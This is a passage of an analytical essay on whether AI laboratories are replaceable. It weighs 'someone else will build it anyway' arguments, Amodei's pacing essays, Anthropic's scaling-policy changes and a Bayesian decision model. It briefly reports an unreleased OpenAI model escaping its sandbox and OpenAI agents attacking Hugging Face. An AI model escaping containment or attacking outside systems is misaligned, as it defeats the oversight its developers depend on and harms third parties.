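| Somebody else would eventually have built large language models | Google was enlarging its own models before GPT-3 | Google was partly responding to GPT and GPT-2 | High |
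| OpenAI brought forward the step to models as large as GPT-3 | Google had far more computing power but did not get there first, and Microsoft's staff were sceptical | Google was close behind and would soon have taken the same step | Moderate |
| Closing OpenAI in 2018 or 2019 would have delayed language models less than never founding it | The GPT paper was public, and rivals wanted the staff | Nobody else might have paid for a model like GPT-3, so the two delays could be similar | Moderate |
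| Without ChatGPT, another company or OpenAI itself would soon have released a popular chatbot | Character.AI was open, and GPT-4 had finished training | ChatGPT's popularity was a lucky surprise that others might not have repeated | Fairly high for a release, moderate for its popularity |
| ChatGPT made Google release its own chatbot sooner | Google had the technology but acted only after the launch | Google was about to release one anyway | High |
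| ChatGPT increased investment in the whole field | Nvidia's value and spending on AI rose steeply afterwards | Any successful AI product would have done the same | Moderate |
| OpenAI changed how AI companies are organised and what they publish | Its nonprofit control was unusual, and Google restricted papers after ChatGPT | Commercial pressure would have led to similar secrecy | Fairly high for OpenAI's own structure, low for publication across the industry |

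## How much weight the judgment can bear in present choices

People deciding whether to found, join, fund, slow or pause an AI laboratory often rely on the belief that if one laboratory does not build a system, another will. Altman used a version of this belief in 2015 as a reason to start a laboratory. OpenAI's history gives some support to the belief, but much less to the conclusions people draw from it.

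### "Someone else will build it anyway"

Spelled out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. If this laboratory does not build the technology, another will.
2. The other laboratory will build it at about the same time, with about the same effects.
3. So the world will turn out much the same whatever this laboratory does.
4. Nobody does wrong by doing something that leaves the world much the same.
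5. Therefore this laboratory does nothing wrong by building the technology.

For large language models, the record supports the first premise well and the second only in part. The fourth is a moral claim, which history cannot settle.

Barnett and colleagues draw a different conclusion from a similar starting point. They expect AI that replaces workers to beat AI that assists them, because it doesn't take up a person's time. A thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms unattended, whereas a better vacuum cleaner still needs someone to push it. They therefore think companies have no lasting choice between the two kinds of AI and can only hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. They favour hastening it, since they expect it to bring great wealth and cures that could extend billions of lives.

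But if a company can hasten a technology, the date it arrives depends partly on that company's choices, and premise 2 is false. Their case for building rests on the claim that full automation would be good. Someone who thought it dangerous could accept everything they say about inevitability and still decide to wait.

### What a delay is worth

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if researchers used the time to make AI systems safer. His argument doesn't depend on anyone being able to prevent AI that capable altogether.

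Amodei also thinks a delay would have been worth much less in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. The models of that time could do little to deceive people or act on their own, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, the value of a year's delay depends on when it happens. OpenAI may have brought chatbots forward by a year or more with little harm to safety research, provided that it did not also bring forward the more dangerous systems that came later. However, Amodei was running a competing laboratory in 2023, so he has a reason to think a pause would have been pointless. Governments could also have used the time to write laws, which does not require a dangerous model to study.

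Delay does harm too. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei expects, some people will die because of any delay. "It was coming anyway" is therefore a poor answer both to people who fear AI and to people who are waiting for its benefits.

A delay can also change which technology comes first. Drago wants companies to build AI that makes workers more productive before others build AI that replaces them. He argues that the market for these productivity tools is strongest while ordinary people still have money to spend. If full automation came first and put enough people out of work, the tools might never become competitive. This argument is speculative, but if it is right, a temporary delay could have a permanent effect.

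### When everyone reasons this way

Predicting that someone else will build a technology can help make the prediction true. The blogger jodi7768 argues in *The inevitability fetish* that technology companies call AI inevitable because they need investors to believe it and pay for the data, computing power and energy needed to build it. This is probably right about the pace of investment, but investors' confidence alone could not have made GPT-4 work.

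The same essay separates three claims that people tend to treat as one: that nobody can stop AI, that nobody should stop it, and that everyone should build it as fast as possible. People agree that death is inevitable, for example, but still go to great lengths to postpone it.

A calculation with invented figures shows why a single laboratory can be replaceable when the group is not. Suppose ten laboratories trying to build a system each have a constant discovery rate of 0.2 a year. Their combined rate is 2 a year, so the expected wait is six months.

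| What the laboratories do | Combined rate per year | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| All ten continue | 2 | 6 months |
| One stops | 1.8 | 6 months and 20 days |
| All ten work at half speed | 1 | 1 year |
| Nine stop | 0.2 | 5 years |

If any one of the ten laboratories stopped alone, it would delay the system by only about 20 days. If all ten continue for that reason, each will have correctly assumed that the other nine would continue. But if they all agreed to work at half speed, the delay would be six months, nine times as long as if one stopped completely.

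### Responsibility without a difference

Even if a laboratory made no difference, it might still be responsible for what it built. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist with a family to support and no job. An older colleague can get him a job at a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons, but George opposes such weapons. If he refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will pursue the research more eagerly. If only the consequences count, George should obviously take the job. Williams thought this reasoning reached its answer much too quickly, because it gives almost no weight to whether George or someone else does the work.

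A simpler case also counts against premise 4. If two people independently shoot a third, and either shot would have been fatal, neither can excuse himself by saying that the victim would have died anyway. Most of what an AI company does is nothing like a shooting, but the example shows that "it would have happened anyway" is not a general excuse, so anyone who uses it to excuse an AI company's actions has to explain why it applies to them.

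How long OpenAI's rivals would have taken is important to people who still hold that only consequences matter. It is less important to those who side with Williams, since a builder could be to blame even if a rival was only a week behind.

George's case also raises the question of whether the replacement would behave the same way. A careful chemist in a weapons laboratory might do less harm than an eager one. Some AI companies defend themselves with similar reasoning.

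### The same standard for harms and benefits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes this kind of argument for Anthropic. He says the company's founders believed that by building AI carefully they could make the overall risk lower than it would be without Anthropic. They expected other companies to copy its safety methods and compete for staff who cared about them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice once a few candidates have mentioned it.

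On this account, Anthropic is largely replaceable as a builder of powerful AI, because many others could build it, but much less replaceable as an example of how to build it safely. That may be true, but it needs evidence. Anyone who argues that others would have caused a laboratory's harms anyway must also explain why others would not have been just as likely to provide its benefits.

Let B be the benefits of a laboratory's work and H the harms, measured in the same units. Let r_B and r_H be the shares of each that other people would have produced without it. The laboratory's net effect is then

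(1 − r_B) × B − (1 − r_H) × H

If the two shares are equal, this becomes (1 − r) × (B − H). Replaceability then reduces the size of the laboratory's effect but cannot turn a harmful laboratory into a beneficial one. Suppose the benefits are 100 and the harms 120. If nobody else would have produced either, the net effect is −20. If others would have produced 90 per cent of both, it is −2. But if others would have produced 95 per cent of the harms and only 80 per cent of the benefits, the net effect is 20 − 6, or +14. The defence of the laboratory then depends entirely on the difference between those two percentages.

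Amodei's evidence for such a gap is mostly his own experience of recruiting, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. He also admits that Anthropic's example works best when the company leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". By his own account, then, rivals would not have produced all the harm without Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic leads others to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety, and that its safety standards are too low to make this a good bargain. He also worries that candidates may praise a practice to improve their chances of a job at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of what attracts staff. Neither writer has measured the two shares, so it remains unclear whether Anthropic's net effect is good or bad.

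Critics of AI companies have to meet the same standard. Someone who blames OpenAI for starting a race can't dismiss its useful products as things Google would have released anyway, unless they have some reason to think Google would have released them without the race.

Drago applies a version of this test to Barnett and colleagues, who describe full automation as inevitable while recruiting engineers to bring it about. He compares them to Marx, who called the workers' revolution a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet to help start it. Barnett and colleagues could reply that the engineers will make automation arrive sooner, but that would bring forward the job losses as well as the cures.

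### Why 2026 is unlike 2015

OpenAI was probably hard to replace in its early years because so few others would bet heavily on a single very large text predictor. Today everyone in the industry knows that large language models work, so another laboratory that builds one adds much less. A laboratory with an idea that all others have overlooked may still be as hard to replace as OpenAI was.

Reaching the front of the field is also harder than it was. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the most advanced work and that others will struggle to catch up. Amodei, by contrast, describes a world with "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI. Both may be right if many companies can build powerful systems but only two can currently build the best ones. In September, Karpf (2026) wrote in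 *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and "beating OpenAI at its own game". So OpenAI has proved replaceable as the leader, although its own former staff founded the company that overtook it.

Followers can also be close behind the leader. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the best models overall. That estimate is now more than a year old, and a short lag doesn't show how quickly others would progress without a leader to follow. Companies can follow a leader by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants measures against unauthorised distillation. If distillation is common, some of the apparent backup causes depend on the laboratories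 they are supposed to replace.

The largest change may be that AI now helps to build AI. Amodei says that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly for this reason. A delay of a few weeks matters more when progress is fast. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory is delayed by six weeks. The delay leaves its capability about 8 per cent lower than it would have been if capability doubles every year, and about 38 per cent lower if it doubles every two months. If better AI also speeds up research, a laboratory that pulls ahead may keep extending its lead. That would make one laboratory's choices more important than in 2015, even though its rivals are stronger.

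A pause also differs from never founding a laboratory. If OpenAI had never existed, its researchers would have worked for someone else. A laboratory that pauses usually keeps its researchers, so its rivals gain customers and perhaps investors but not much of its talent, though the rivals can still use everything it has already published. OpenAI's early history therefore bears most directly on founding a laboratory, and only loosely on pausing one.

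### One laboratory stopping, or all of them slowing

Anthropic's policies show how much a company's view of its rivals can affect its promises. Its earlier safety policy required it to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* recounts. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that requirement. Anthropic argues there that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

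The new commitments to delay depend on what competitors are doing and apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines roughly as models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
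| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first row is the replaceability argument written as a company rule. Anthropic promises to wait only when nobody else is about to build the same thing, which is when waiting would delay the technology most. But the table has no row for a close race against careless competitors, the situation that worries people most. Anthropic could still choose to delay in that case, but it has not promised to.

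If several evenly matched laboratories adopted this rule, none would have a significant lead, so the first promise would never apply. The second promise could hold them all to a high standard, but only if each had strong evidence about all the others. One secretive competitor would prevent that. The July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

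Anthropic also had a reason for the change that does not depend on its rivals. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company thought the old policy gave it a reason not to declare a model dangerous, because doing so could trigger expensive protections or even a pause. A commitment to pause can therefore make a company less honest about when a pause is needed.

Later in 2026, both leading companies did slow down, at least for a while. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) noted that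 agreement could be hard to reach. Later that month, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* attributes this to a series of security breaches and says it is unclear whether the pause is still in force.

Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports Altman and Brockman's claim that the September pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position. They presented it as an example of how hard it is to hold back without knowing whether other laboratories apply similar standards. They have an interest in making the harm sound large, but their claim is plausible because OpenAI's customers could easily switch to a competitor.

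Amodei's September essay suggested three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. In November it also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (Diario TI) reports a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, and says Amodei described it as an experiment, not a response to any incident. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial".

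Anthropic also imposed a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei proposes a law that would bind all the leading companies to an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. One would expect this difference if the fear of falling behind limits how long a company will wait alone.

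These pauses are some evidence against the claim that rivals always take advantage of one laboratory's restraint. OpenAI paused in September, and about two months later its main rival, Anthropic, delayed a model too. But this doesn't show that Anthropic was following OpenAI's example. Amodei's September essay cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, so both companies may have been reacting to the same events. Nobody yet knows how much the pauses delayed the field as a whole, if at all.

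Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Thezvi points out that the first reason counts only against a pause that leaves some countries out, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included everyone who matters. The other two reasons would apply even to that pause. Anyone who rejects a pause because "others would continue" should be willing to answer the same question.

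Such an agreement looks distant. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Altman and Brockman have proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, but Webtekno notes that they suggest no way to enforce them. Their preferred measure, how well a model predicts text, is hard to compare between laboratories, as OpenAI's chief scientist admits. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want the law to go much further and have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

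### How far the past should move a decision

Suppose a member of a laboratory's board thinks there is an even chance that individual laboratories make a large difference to when AI advances. She then studies the history and judges that OpenAI made a large difference. She knows such judgments are unreliable, and estimates that she would reach this one 80 per cent of the time if individual laboratories do make such a difference, and 40 per cent if they don't.

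She is then twice as likely to reach her judgment if laboratories matter as if they don't. By Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability, she should multiply her starting odds of 1 to 1 by two, which gives odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of about 67 per cent.

This assumes that a laboratory founded in 2015 is a good guide to laboratories in 2026. If she thinks there is only an even chance of that, she should give half the weight to 67 per cent and half to the 50 per cent she started with:

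0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 50% ≈ 58%

A long study of OpenAI has changed her estimate by about eight percentage points. With the same figures, the opposite judgment would have changed it a little more. She would conclude that OpenAI made no difference 20 per cent of the time if laboratories matter and 60 per cent of the time if they don't. That conclusion would lower her estimate to 25 per cent, or to about 38 per cent once she allows for the change since 2015.

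Whether eight points should change her vote depends on the stakes. Suppose a pause would bring a certain loss of C, and a gain of G only if single laboratories matter. The pause is worthwhile if the probability that they matter is greater than C / G. Moving from 50 to 58 per cent changes the answer only if the loss is between 50 and 58 per cent of the possible gain. She should support the pause at either probability if the gain would be ten times the loss, and oppose it at either if the two are nearly equal.

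She may also be able to get better evidence than the history provides. The pauses of 2026 involve today's companies and technology, so she could look at whether, when OpenAI stopped training, its rivals sped up, slowed down or carried on as before. An engineer with a job offer can ask who else would take the post and how that person would do the job. An investor can find out whether others are ready to invest the same amount.
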